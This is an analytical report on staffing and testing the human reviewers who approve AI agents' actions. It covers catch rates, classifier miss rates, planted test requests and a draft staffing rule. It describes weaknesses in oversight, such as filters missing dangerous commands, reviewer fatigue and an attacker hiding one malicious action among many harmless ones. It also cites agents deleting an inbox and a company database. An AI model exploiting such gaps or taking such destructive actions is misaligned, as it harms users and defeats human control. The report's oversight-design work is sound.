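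Reviewers also get less practice. When people decide everything, each of the fleet's 37 employees handles about 23,700 requests a year, of which two or three are dangerous. If the full classifier passed only the requests it blocked to a single post, each of the 5.2 people who fill it would handle about 690 requests a year, of which 14 would be dangerous. Seeing dangerous requests more often should help them recognise danger, but with only three or four requests a shift they could forget what ordinary work looks like. The company could also give them some harmless requests to review, along with planted dangerous ones.

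The person and the software may also miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the software blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed. Some dangers are hard to recognise, and a reviewer who knows that software has already approved a request may also check it less carefully. A second check is more useful if it uses different information, such as the contents of the volume instead of the agent's description of it.

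Software mistakes can also spread further than a reviewer's misreading of a single request. A badly written rule could let all 200 agents make the same error in one night.

### Which costs fall and which stay

The example fleet costs $3.6 million a year to oversee with seven people at their desks. If the classifier left only ten requests a day, one post could handle them for $520,000 a year, but each request that reached a person would cost about $145 instead of $4.

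That person would also have time to review the requests that the fast filter flagged but the full classifier then cleared, about 194 a day. This would take under ten of the post's 24 hours each day and could catch some of the nine dangerous requests among them each year, at no extra staffing cost.

Replacing the post with an on-call engineer would save more, but even ten blocks a day may be too many. If three in seven blocks led the agent to ask a person, as in OpenAI's snapshot, those requests would wake the engineer on about three nights in four.

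An automated reviewer also doesn't answer agents' questions. When Claude Code stops on its own, it usually does so to offer a choice or ask for information, not to get approval. If half of the example fleet's requests were such questions, even a perfect automated reviewer would leave 50 an hour for people to answer. The company would still need four people on duty and would save about $1.6 million a year instead of $3.1 million.

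Software adds costs of its own. Someone has to write the rules, test the software reviewer with planted dangerous actions, check samples of its approvals, and repeat the tests when the vendor changes the model. Most of this work can be done during office hours, so it costs less than staffing another post around the clock.

The company also needs a plan for when the software fails. If a faulty update made the automated reviewer pass every request to a person, the fleet would send 100 requests an hour to a reviewer who can handle 20. The company would have to pause at least 160 of its 200 agents until it fixed the fault or called in more reviewers.

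## When does oversight stop being meaningful, and what does it cost to prevent that?

Oversight has stopped being meaningful when reviewers refuse dangerous requests no more often than harmless ones. A reviewer who refused 14 percent of all requests at random would stop 14 percent of the dangerous ones without reading any of them. Above that point it is a matter of degree, so a company has to estimate how much danger its reviewers stop and decide whether that is enough. The estimate multiplies three shares:

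share of danger stopped = share sent to a person × share reached in time × catch rate.

If 90 percent of dangerous actions go to a person, reviewers reach 95 percent of those in time, and they refuse half of the ones they reach, they stop 43 percent of all dangerous actions. The result can't exceed the lowest of the three shares. If reviewers refuse only 14 percent of the dangerous actions they reach, a company can't stop more than 14 percent overall, however many actions it sends to them and however quickly they answer.

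### Evidence for each share

If a user has switched approvals off, no one reviews a dangerous action before the agent takes it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that users had let the agent act without approval prompts in 80 of them (28 percent). The share among all dangerous actions may be lower, because incident reports mostly leave out actions that a reviewer stopped.

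Filters also miss some dangerous actions, so human reviewers don't see them. Anthropic's auto mode missed 11 percent of the commands in the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack it with synthetic cases. It missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents software that traces which data went into each file an agent handles. The software missed 11 percent of 120 violations. All three tests used constructed cases. Filters may do worse on real cases, where auto mode missed 17 percent.

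On an ordinary day, seven reviewers reach all but about one of the example fleet's 2,400 requests within ten minutes. But if an outage made all 200 agents ask at once, reviewers would reach only about 12 percent of the requests within that limit. The important measure is the share of dangerous requests they reach in time. If a fifth of the year's dangerous requests came during such surges, that share would fall to 82 percent for the year.

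The catch rate is the least certain of the three. The paid testers' 13.6 percent comes from a single experiment. Hossain and colleagues found much higher rates among 80 unpaid volunteers, who each decided on 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests were dangerous, and many of those looked harmless unless the reviewer knew what the agent had done earlier. In one request, the agent asked to send a file to an approved auditor, but it had built the file from invoice data that the user had told it not to send.

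| What the volunteers saw | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact command as well | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The command, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

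Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary added a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but that gain could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better.

Catch rates would probably be lower than these in real work, because people become reluctant to refuse when danger is rare. The radiologists who read planted mammograms had a criterion 0.44 higher in the clinic than in the laboratory. If the volunteers' criterion rose by as much, their catch rate would fall from 45 to 29 percent with the short description, from 68 to 51 percent with the log, and from 76 to 60 percent with the summary. This is a rough inference from a different job, but it gives plausible values between the 13.6 percent for Anthropic's testers and the 86 percent for airport screeners.

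### What the example fleet's reviewers stop

Keeping seven people on duty at all times takes about 36.5 employees. At $100,000 each, they cost $3.65 million a year, which is $18,250 for each of the 200 agents and $4.17 for each request. The $100,000 is an assumption, but close to the US average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of $54 per hour worked comes to about $103,000 a year for someone with the leave and sick days of APCO's sample dispatcher.

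Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, which is ten times the rate assumed in earlier examples. Nobody has measured the true rate. The fleet would make 2.4 dangerous requests a day, or 876 a year. If all of them reach a reviewer in time and the catch rate is 13.6 percent, the team stops about one every three days and approves about two a day. The team spends about $31,000 for each one it stops, so review pays for itself only if the average dangerous request would have caused at least that much damage.

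The cost of stopping a dangerous request also depends on how long the reviewer has been working. At about 14 requests an hour, she passes her 50th after about three and a half hours. If her catch rate then drops to 5 percent, as the testers' did, each dangerous request she stops costs about $83,000.

If only one request in 10,000 is dangerous, these costs are ten times as high, and at the testers' catch rate the team would spend about $310,000 for each dangerous request it stopped. A company that uses agents to sort documents should probably not pay that. A company whose agents can delete its only copy of customers' bookings might, but removing that permission would be better.

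### Sending people fewer requests

Suppose software settles most requests, including the easy ones, and sends people ten an hour that take six minutes each. The offered load falls from five to one. With three reviewers on duty, 9 percent of the requests sent to people wait, compared with about a third in the original plan. The company needs 15.6 employees at a total cost of $1.56 million a year, or about $7,800 per agent. Each request that reaches a person costs about $18.

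The filter also misses some dangerous requests. At an assumed miss rate of 10 percent, which is in line with the tests above, 88 of the 876 dangerous requests each year go ahead without anyone seeing them. The table, which excludes the cost of the software, shows how many of the remaining requests human reviewers would stop at different catch rates.

| Catch rate | Stopped a year, all requests reviewed | Cost of each | Stopped a year, ten requests an hour reviewed | Cost of each |
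|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | 44 | $83,000 | 39 | $40,000 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 119 | $31,000 | 107 | $15,000 |
| 29% (short description, adjusted for rarity) | 254 | $14,000 | 229 | $6,800 |
| 60% (summary, adjusted for rarity) | 526 | $6,900 | 473 | $3,300 |
| 86% (airport screeners) | 753 | $4,800 | 678 | $2,300 |

At any given catch rate, the filter halves the cost of stopping each dangerous request but lets more of them through. To stop as many as before, reviewers need a catch rate about a ninth higher, such as 15.1 percent instead of 13.6. They would probably achieve that, because they have twice as long for each request and about one in 111 of the requests they see is dangerous, instead of one in 1,000. If the filter missed half the dangerous requests, though, reviewers would have to double their catch rate to stop as many as before.

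When software also blocks actions itself, companies should compare designs by how much danger gets through and what the whole system costs, rather than by the cost per danger stopped. Suppose the company lets auto mode's blocks stand, which stops 83 percent of dangers, and has a single post review the requests that the fast filter flagged but the full classifier cleared. That post would see about 91 dangerous requests a year. At the testers' catch rate, it would stop about 12 of them, at more than $40,000 each, the highest of the three designs. Yet people and software together would stop about 84 percent of the danger, for $520,000 a year plus the cost of the software.

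### Spending on the right share

An eighth reviewer would raise the share of requests reached within ten minutes from 99.96 percent to almost 100 percent. If the catch rate stayed at 13.6 percent, that would stop one more dangerous request about every 20 years, at a cost of more than $10 million. Hiring more reviewers to shorten waits is worthwhile when requests come in surges or idle agents are expensive, but it does almost nothing for safety on an ordinary day.

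The same $520,000 could pay for more careful reading. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people who saw the log took about 22 seconds longer than people who saw only the short description. If reviewers in the example fleet took that much longer on every request, eight would be as busy as seven are now. If their catch rate then rose from 29 to 51 percent, the study's adjusted rates for the short description and the log, the team would stop about 190 more dangerous requests a year, at about $2,700 each. It would also refuse about 50 more harmless requests a day, and each refusal would delay an agent's work.

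This calculation depends on 20 volunteers per display and an adjustment borrowed from radiology, so the $2,700 could easily be wrong by a factor of several. But it is so far below $10 million that the order of priorities probably still holds. A company that already answers most requests promptly should next spend money on improving what reviewers see and giving them more time to look at it.

Better displays need to explain what an action would do. In 31 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt showed a command but gave the user little idea of its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

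### Warning thresholds

Catch rates take time to measure, so a company also needs indicators that change sooner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking how long requests have been in the queue, how many requests each reviewer approves per hour, how long she spends on them, how often she overrides the system, and how many planted errors she catches. It leaves each organisation to set its own warning levels.

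The table lists suggested levels for the example fleet. "Measured" means the effect was observed in people reviewing agents' actions. "Inferred" means the level comes from a calculation or another kind of work, and "assumed" means it was chosen without direct evidence.

| Sign | Warning level | Reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | Above 70%, averaged over a shift | Operators of drones and similar systems did worse above this level | Inferred |
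| Requests per person per hour | Above 14 at three minutes each, or 7 at six minutes | 70% of an hour divided by the planned time | Inferred |
| Time on watch, reviewing requests | 50 requests without a break, or about 3.5 hours | Testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5% | Measured, in one experiment |
| Time on watch, watching agents live | 20 to 30 minutes | Laboratory studies of vigilance | Inferred |
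| Reading time for one request | Under 30 seconds | Volunteers who saw the full record typically took 33 to 39 seconds | Inferred |
| Median reading time for the team | Under half its usual level | A fall this large is unlikely to come from practice alone | Assumed |
| Catch rate on planted requests | Below 50% | More danger gets through than reviewers stop | Assumed |

Seven reviewers are busy 71 percent of the time, so the example fleet is already at the first warning level and has no room to grow. The company should average utilisation over a whole shift because a single hour's figure typically varies by about ten percentage points by chance.

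The 70 percent level has some support beyond the studies Cummings and Mitchell cite. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* reports an experiment with 74 people in which vehicles waited longer for attention when their operators were busier. But no single limit is likely to suit every team. Niggli's *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality* describes a study of 102 Swiss hospitals in which the occupancy level above which deaths rose ranged from 42 to 96 percent. Small hospitals had lower thresholds because their occupancy varied more. Small teams of reviewers face similar swings in workload and may need a warning level below 70 percent.

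The table sets no lower limit on workload, though the three reviewers in the filtered design would be busy only a third of the time. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) simulates operators who notice less when they have too much or too little to do. That pattern is an assumption of the simulation, so the results can't show where boredom begins to matter.

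Utilisation also falls when reviewers skim, so a company should check it alongside reading time and treat a fall in both as a warning.

Reading time should include only the time a reviewer spends working on the open request. In *Habituation at the Gate*, the median time from submission to decision rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience, while they wrote 22 percent fewer comments per review. Most likely, reviewers left the code waiting longer and gave it less attention.

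*Habituation at the Gate* also suggests checking reviewers who approve many changes in a row. A long run of approvals is weak evidence of inattention when dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only dangerous requests has a 61 percent chance of approving all of the next 500.

A sudden rise in requests per person may also be an attack. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. When most of the harmless actions went to review, the tired reviewer approved the malicious one 40 percent of the time. When only about a quarter went to review, the reviewer always stopped the malicious action, until the attacker added about twice as many harmless ones. How fast reviewers tire is an assumption in the simulation, but a company can easily check the source of a surge before its reviewers work through it.

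The catch-rate threshold has to reflect more than costs. The lowest catch rate at which review pays for itself is the review cost per request divided by the product of the danger rate and the average damage per dangerous request. If each dangerous request would do $100,000 of damage, that rate is 4 percent when one request in 1,000 is dangerous and 42 percent when one in 10,000 is. A team that stops 4 percent of dangerous requests might save its employer money, but it would be hard to call that meaningful oversight. Half is a defensible minimum, and a company whose agents could injure people should set a much higher one.

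### Testing a live team

The only practical way to measure a team's catch rate is to plant dangerous requests among the real ones, as airports do with images of threats. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces the idea to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

For AI agents, software would plant test requests in the ordinary queue, in the same format as real ones and with a believable history. The company should tell reviewers that it does this, but not when. It should choose the times at random so that the tests cover nights, busy hours and the ends of shifts. For each test, it should record the queue length and how many requests the reviewer had already handled. Some of the planted dangers should be visible only in the agent's earlier steps, because Hossain and colleagues' volunteers missed 28 percent of such dangers even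 with the summary, compared with 18 percent of those visible in the request itself.

The company should also plant harmless requests that look alarming, such as a request to delete a volume that really is empty. Otherwise a reviewer could score well by refusing everything that mentions deletion. Asking for a short reason with each refusal shows whether the reviewer recognised the danger or guessed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests also testing reviewers' understanding by having them reconstruct what happened in a finished piece of work and point out where somebody could have stepped in.

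Telling people immediately whether an alarm was a test may lead them to dismiss real threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues warn in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted image. A reviewer who learns that the action she refused wasn't a test might likewise approve it. The software should keep the action blocked until somebody has investigated, whatever message it shows.

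### How many tests a reliable estimate needs

Measuring a whole team's catch rate to within five percentage points takes about 385 planted requests, and measuring it to within ten takes about 96. At the airport's rate of one in 45, the example fleet's reviewers would complete 385 in about a week. If they caught 45 percent or less that week, it would be good evidence that their true catch rate is below 50 percent. Measuring night shifts alone as precisely would take about three weeks. The tests would use spare reviewing time worth about $59,000 a year.

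Comparing individual reviewers takes longer. Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. Each person needs n = k × R ÷ (1 − R) tests, where R is the target reliability and k depends on how much people differ. At this airport, k was about 54.

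| Reliability | Suitable use | Tests per person | Weeks, all requests reviewed | Weeks, ten requests an hour reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Comparing groups, or a first indication | 125 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.8 | Minimum for decisions such as retraining | 214 | 21 | 10 |
| 0.9 | Preferable for such decisions | 481 | 47 | 22 |

The last column assumes one planted request for every five real ones. At one in 45, three reviewers on duty would see so few planted requests that establishing even a reliability of 0.7 would take about a year. The higher rate would raise the share of requests that wait from 9 to 14 percent, which the team could easily handle.

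Reviewers of agents may need more tests than airport screeners do. The screeners found most planted images, and luck affects a score more when the catch rate is near 50 percent. If reviewers had a catch rate near 50 percent and differed from each other only as much as the screeners did, each would need roughly twice as many tests. Very easy tests also increase the number needed. As the screeners' average score rose above 90 percent, the gaps between their scores shrank, and the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 per person. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when scores approach 90 percent.

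Planted tests also overstate how well people catch real threats. When the same airport sent people through security with real prohibited items hidden in their bags, screeners found 79 percent of the items, a lower rate than for planted images. Still, a screener whose planted-image score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the hidden item. Planted tests can therefore show which reviewers are better and whether a team is getting worse, but a score of 80 percent isn't proof that reviewers stop 80 percent of real dangers.

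A company could check the gap in the same way. An engineer would give a real agent, working on a copy of the system, a task that leads it to ask for something harmful, such as deleting a live database. About 100 such tests would measure the catch rate to within ten percentage points. A much lower rate than for the planted requests would mean that the planted ones had become too easy to recognise.

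## What staffing rules should follow?

The law requires human oversight of some AI systems, but it almost never specifies how many people that takes. The European Union's AI Act divides the duty between the provider, which develops or sells a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. According to *Article 14*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, the provider must make it possible for overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

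The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. "Support" could include enough colleagues to share the work, but neither article limits how many hours overseers work or how many requests they handle, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

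The two articles specify a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as identifying someone's face in camera footage. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. A deployer that acts on matches around the clock would need to keep two posts staffed, which takes about ten employees and costs about $1 million a year at the illustrative salary.

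Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 moved the start date for uses such as employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives 2 August 2028. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards that companies need. It also excludes software meant only for automation or efficiency from the definition of "safety component", which helps decide which systems count as high-risk. The duties would probably apply to an agent that ranks job applicants but not to one that restarts servers and frees disk space.

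The provider's instructions could still set a staffing number. If they specified that one person should review at most 14 requests an hour, Article 26 would oblige the deployer to take steps to comply. Few providers will want to set a low limit, because it makes their product more expensive to run. Without a number, compliance can become a formality. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight.

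Singapore's guidance is written for agents and addresses the problem more directly. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's technology regulator, IMDA, acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. It recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and regular audits of the people who approve them. It advises companies to look for reviewers who rarely reject anything, answer very quickly, or decide very differently from their colleagues. Very fast answers are stronger evidence of careless review than rare rejections, which are expected when few actions are dangerous.

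IMDA sets no maximum workload, though one of its case studies shows a company trying to reduce workload. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while approval of a shell command can be permanent within a project. The software requests approval again if a familiar command looks suspicious. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Australia's industry department funded, likewise lets each organisation set its own warning levels.

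### Where the law does set numbers

Rules for other kinds of supervision are more specific.

| Work | Limit | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear control rooms, crew | At least two senior operators and two operators per shift at a site with one reactor, while it runs | A condition of the plant's licence |
| US nuclear control rooms, hours | 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days | Documented waivers and a yearly review |
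| US air traffic controllers | Ten hours in a row and a full day off each week, except in emergencies | The aviation authority, which also employs most controllers |
| US small drones | One aircraft at a time for each pilot, under the 2016 rule | Pilot certificates, with waivers for operators who show that more is safe |
| US remote vehicle assistants | No federal standard | None |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its minimum crews in 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to NRC guidance. The current table is in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. While a reactor runs, a senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed person at the controls at all times. At APCO's rates of leave and breaks, filling the four posts takes about 21 employees. Under the table, two running reactors need five people if they share a control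 room and seven if each has its own. Similarly, one pooled team of reviewers needs less slack than two separate teams.

Inspectors can check such a rule to the minute. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes a lapse of about four minutes at the Shearon Harris plant in November 1994, while the reactor was at power. Both operators had left the control room, leaving the senior operator with three trainees. When one trainee realised that nobody licensed was supervising him, the senior operator paged an operator to come back.

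A limit of 72 hours a week still allows six 12-hour shifts, so the eCFR's *Work hours* section adds a longer-term limit. Plants can choose between a minimum number of days off and an average of 54 hours a week over at most six weeks. The industry's trade body had asked to average the 54 hours over a quarter, according to the Federal Register (2011). A longer averaging period lets an employer offset a run of exhausting weeks with quiet ones much later.

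A plant that wants someone to exceed the work-hour limits must assess that person face to face, no more than four hours before the extra work begins, and record why the extra work was necessary (eCFR rules on waivers). Every year it must also review hours and waivers for signs that it employs too few people. A company that oversees AI agents could easily copy this review. Frequent exceptions show that a roster is too small, even if nobody has made a mistake yet.

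Regulators also relax these limits when staff are scarce. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the NRC offered plants exemptions if they managed fatigue in other ways. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the NRC proposed in June 2026 to let plants replace the ordinary limits with other controls for up to 60 days when outside events force staff to stay on site. Companies that run AI agents have a weaker case for such exceptions, because pausing agents usually just delays work, while shutting down a reactor can leave a region short of electricity.

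The NRC now offers an alternative to its fixed table. Under the eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, applicants for a newer kind of licence propose their own crew, support the proposal with an analysis of what operators have to do, and need the NRC's approval. The plant must then keep to the approved plan (eCFR). According to NRC guidance, the aim is to match staffing to the plant's design and its operators' workload. Plants that can stay safe without operators' help face a lighter staffing requirement. In either case, licensed operators must be able to start a shutdown immediately from where they are. Summer Yue could not do this when her agent was deleting her inbox.

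The rules for air traffic controllers and drone pilots each have a feature worth borrowing. Britain has long limited controllers to about two hours on duty before a half-hour break, so its rules limit continuous attention as well as shift length. The drone rule starts from the strictest possible ratio of drones to pilots and requires the operator to prove that a higher one is safe.

Remote vehicle assistants are the closest match to overseers of agents and have the fewest rules. In March, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that he was preparing a bill on where assistants work, their qualifications, communication delays and reporting. The announcement mentions no limit on vehicles per assistant. Reporting requirements might have to come before such a limit, because a regulator can't calculate assistants' workload without the request rates that the companies withheld.

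### Counting people, calculating workload or testing

A fixed ratio is the easiest rule to check. An inspector can count the reviewers and the agents, and the rule can be applied before anyone has data on catch rates. Queensland's nurse ratios are the best evidence so far that a staffing law can save lives. But agents are harder to count than patients. If the law allowed 29 agents per reviewer, a company could merge its 200 agents into 20 that each did ten times the work, and would then need one reviewer instead of seven. A ratio also doesn't account for workload, so it would still require only seven reviewers for the original 200 agents if they asked for review twice as often.

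A workload formula adjusts to such changes. With a utilisation limit of 70 percent, it would be

reviewers on duty ≥ requests per hour × hours per request ÷ 0.7.

For the example fleet this gives 100 × 0.05 ÷ 0.7, or 7.1, so the company needs eight. If software took over most of the requests, the required number would fall without a change in the law, so the formula suits a technology that changes every few months.

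The employer supplies the hours per request, so rushed reviews would lower the staffing requirement. If reviewers began to skim and spent one minute on each request, the formula would require only three reviewers, and the company could cut five posts. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the review time in the formula at whatever it was when the team last passed a test of its catch rate.

A performance test measures the result that the other two rules are meant to produce but may not. A company could pass by hiring more reviewers, giving them better information or removing dangerous permissions from its agents, and it would have good reason to choose whichever works best for the money. A company with 50 reviewers who approve everything would fail. But testing costs more than counting reviewers, and a company that writes its own test can make it easy. Test results also arrive too late to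 help on a night when half the team is ill.

US nuclear plants already check their drug-testing laboratories by sending them blind samples whose contents the plants know. Pillsbury reports that the NRC now proposes to end plants' yearly audits of these laboratories, partly because it considers the blind samples and federal inspections sufficient. A regulator or an independent firm could supply planted requests to test human reviewers of AI agents in much the same way.

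### A draft rule

The draft rule below combines these approaches because each covers a weakness of the others. It would apply to any agent that can cause serious harm that is hard to reverse, whether or not the agent asks for approval first. Otherwise a company could escape the rule by switching approvals off. The thresholds in the draft are the provisional warning thresholds suggested for the example fleet, and a regulator should revise them as evidence arrives.

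| Provision | Draft rule | Effect on the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum on duty | While covered agents run, at least one qualified reviewer is at a desk and can stop any of them from there. A colleague covers her breaks, or the agents pause | None |
| Workload | Requests, including planted ones, fill at most 70 percent of reviewers' time over a shift | Eight reviewers instead of seven, or nine fewer agents |
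| Continuous work | A break or change of task after 50 requests or 30 minutes of live watching, and ten hours off between shifts | A break about every four hours |
| No answer in time | The action doesn't run, and the agent learns that nobody made a decision | About 11 requests a year wait beyond a ten-minute limit |
| Too few staff | The company pauses agents until the workload is back within the limit | 36 agents pause if two of the eight reviewers are missing |
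| Planted tests | People and software together stop at least half of the planted dangers, and reviewers refuse at least half of those they see | About 4,900 tests a quarter |
| Published figures | Requests, staffing, utilisation, share reached in time, catch rate and hours of paused agents, every quarter | One short report |

The workload limit has the largest effect on costs. Keeping eight reviewers at their desks costs about $4.2 million a year, compared with $3.65 million for seven. The company could instead keep seven reviewers and run 191 agents. Since an hour at a post costs $59, the eighth reviewer is worth hiring if each of the nine additional agents does more than about $6.60 worth of work an hour. An office-hours employee who spent all her time writing new test requests would add $100,000, bringing the total to about 17 percent more than the company would pay without the rule.

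Sending people fewer requests remains the cheaper option. Suppose software leaves reviewers ten requests an hour, the company plants two fake ones, and each takes six minutes. Two reviewers would be busy 60 percent of the time, which is within the limit, but about one request in eight would wait more than ten minutes, so about 28 genuine requests a day would expire. A third reviewer would prevent nearly all of these expirations and cost $520,000 a year. A regulator can let the company decide whether to add one, because an expired request stops the action and the result is lost work. If unanswered actions went ahead, slow answers would be a safety problem and the law would need to limit waiting times as well.

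The test requirement would be harder to meet than the staffing requirements. A team that did no better than Anthropic's paid testers would fail by a wide margin, whatever its size. Rough estimates based on Hossain and colleagues' volunteers suggest that reviewers who saw only a short description would also fail, while those who saw a log of the agent's earlier steps would barely pass. So the rule would push most companies to improve what reviewers see before hiring anyone.

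Requiring people and software together to stop half of the dangers also keeps companies from hiding a weak filter. If a filter let 10 percent of dangers through unseen, reviewers would have to catch 56 percent of the rest. A company that failed the test would have to withdraw the permissions involved, such as permission to delete databases, until it passed a new one. With 4,900 tests a quarter, the fleet's measured catch rate would be accurate to about 1.4 percentage points, so chance would rarely change the result. A small company's result would be less certain, so the regulator should act only if it was clearly below half.

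Companies should publish quarterly totals but not hourly rosters, which an attacker could use to find when oversight is weakest at night. The figures would be most useful if every company calculated them the same way. The EU's postponement gives companies about a year to collect them before the first oversight duties take effect. Regulators could then set staffing levels using evidence from AI agents instead of evidence from drones and airport scanners.

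### Small companies

For a company with two agents and one request an hour, keeping one post filled would probably cost more than the agents are worth. The company could run them only in office hours, share a reviewing team with similar companies, or remove the dangerous permissions so that the rule no longer applies. Removing the permissions would be the best choice for many small companies, even without a law.

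Testing takes less work than it seems. If the company planted one test request for every five real ones, it would have about 96 results in three weeks, enough to estimate its catch rate to within ten percentage points. Small companies could also share the work of writing tests. Pillsbury describes a similar arrangement in the NRC's June proposal, which would require plants with very few workers to join a shared pool for random drug tests, so that nobody could predict who would be tested next.

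Lawmakers often exempt small companies altogether, and the Official Journal of the European Union calls for applying the AI Act to them proportionately. Such leniency makes sense for paperwork but less for catch rates. When the agent of PocketOS, a small supplier, deleted the database, the car-rental businesses that relied on PocketOS suffered too. Exemptions are better based on what an agent can damage than on the size of the company that owns it.

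### False comfort

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that they rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests people can't do. He argues that these policies can do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and letting vendors and agencies shift the blame to the person assigned to oversee them. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to review and approve both.

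Green's argument is a strong objection to a staffing ratio on its own. A company could hire eight reviewers, meet every limit on hours and requests, and still stop hardly any danger, while telling customers that it complied with the law. The planted tests partly answer the objection, because they provide the evidence he asks for and a failed test takes permissions away from the agent. They also make it harder to blame one reviewer for a missed danger when the company knew that its whole team was missing half.

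A certificate of compliance could still mislead people. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a team that catches exactly half approves 438 dangerous requests a year. Companies should therefore have to publish the share of planted dangerous requests that their teams approved next to any statement that they passed.

The tests also can't show whether a company should use an agent for a particular job. An agent that ranks job applicants unfairly might never make a request that looks dangerous on its own, and its reviewers could score well on planted dangers while it kept ranking people unfairly. Green is right that somebody has to decide whether to use the agent at all before anyone draws up a roster.

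### Better software

Some people will object that automated reviewers are making such rules obsolete. Software did far better than people in Anthropic's experiment and is likely to keep improving. A law requiring people to approve every action would be expensive and could make agents less safe.

The draft rule avoids this because it doesn't require any particular share of requests to go to people. Blocks made by software count towards the share of danger stopped, and fewer reviewers are required when they get fewer requests. If a classifier passed only ten requests a day to the example fleet's reviewers, one post would satisfy the workload limit.

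Apart from any case for human approval, that last post is worth keeping because agents still need answers to questions and somebody has to step in when the software fails. A company wanting to run its fleet with nobody on duty could apply for a waiver, as drone operators do when they want one pilot to fly several aircraft. The company should have to show, on tests written by somebody else, that its software stops as much danger alone as with people, and that the agents shut down safely if the software breaks down.
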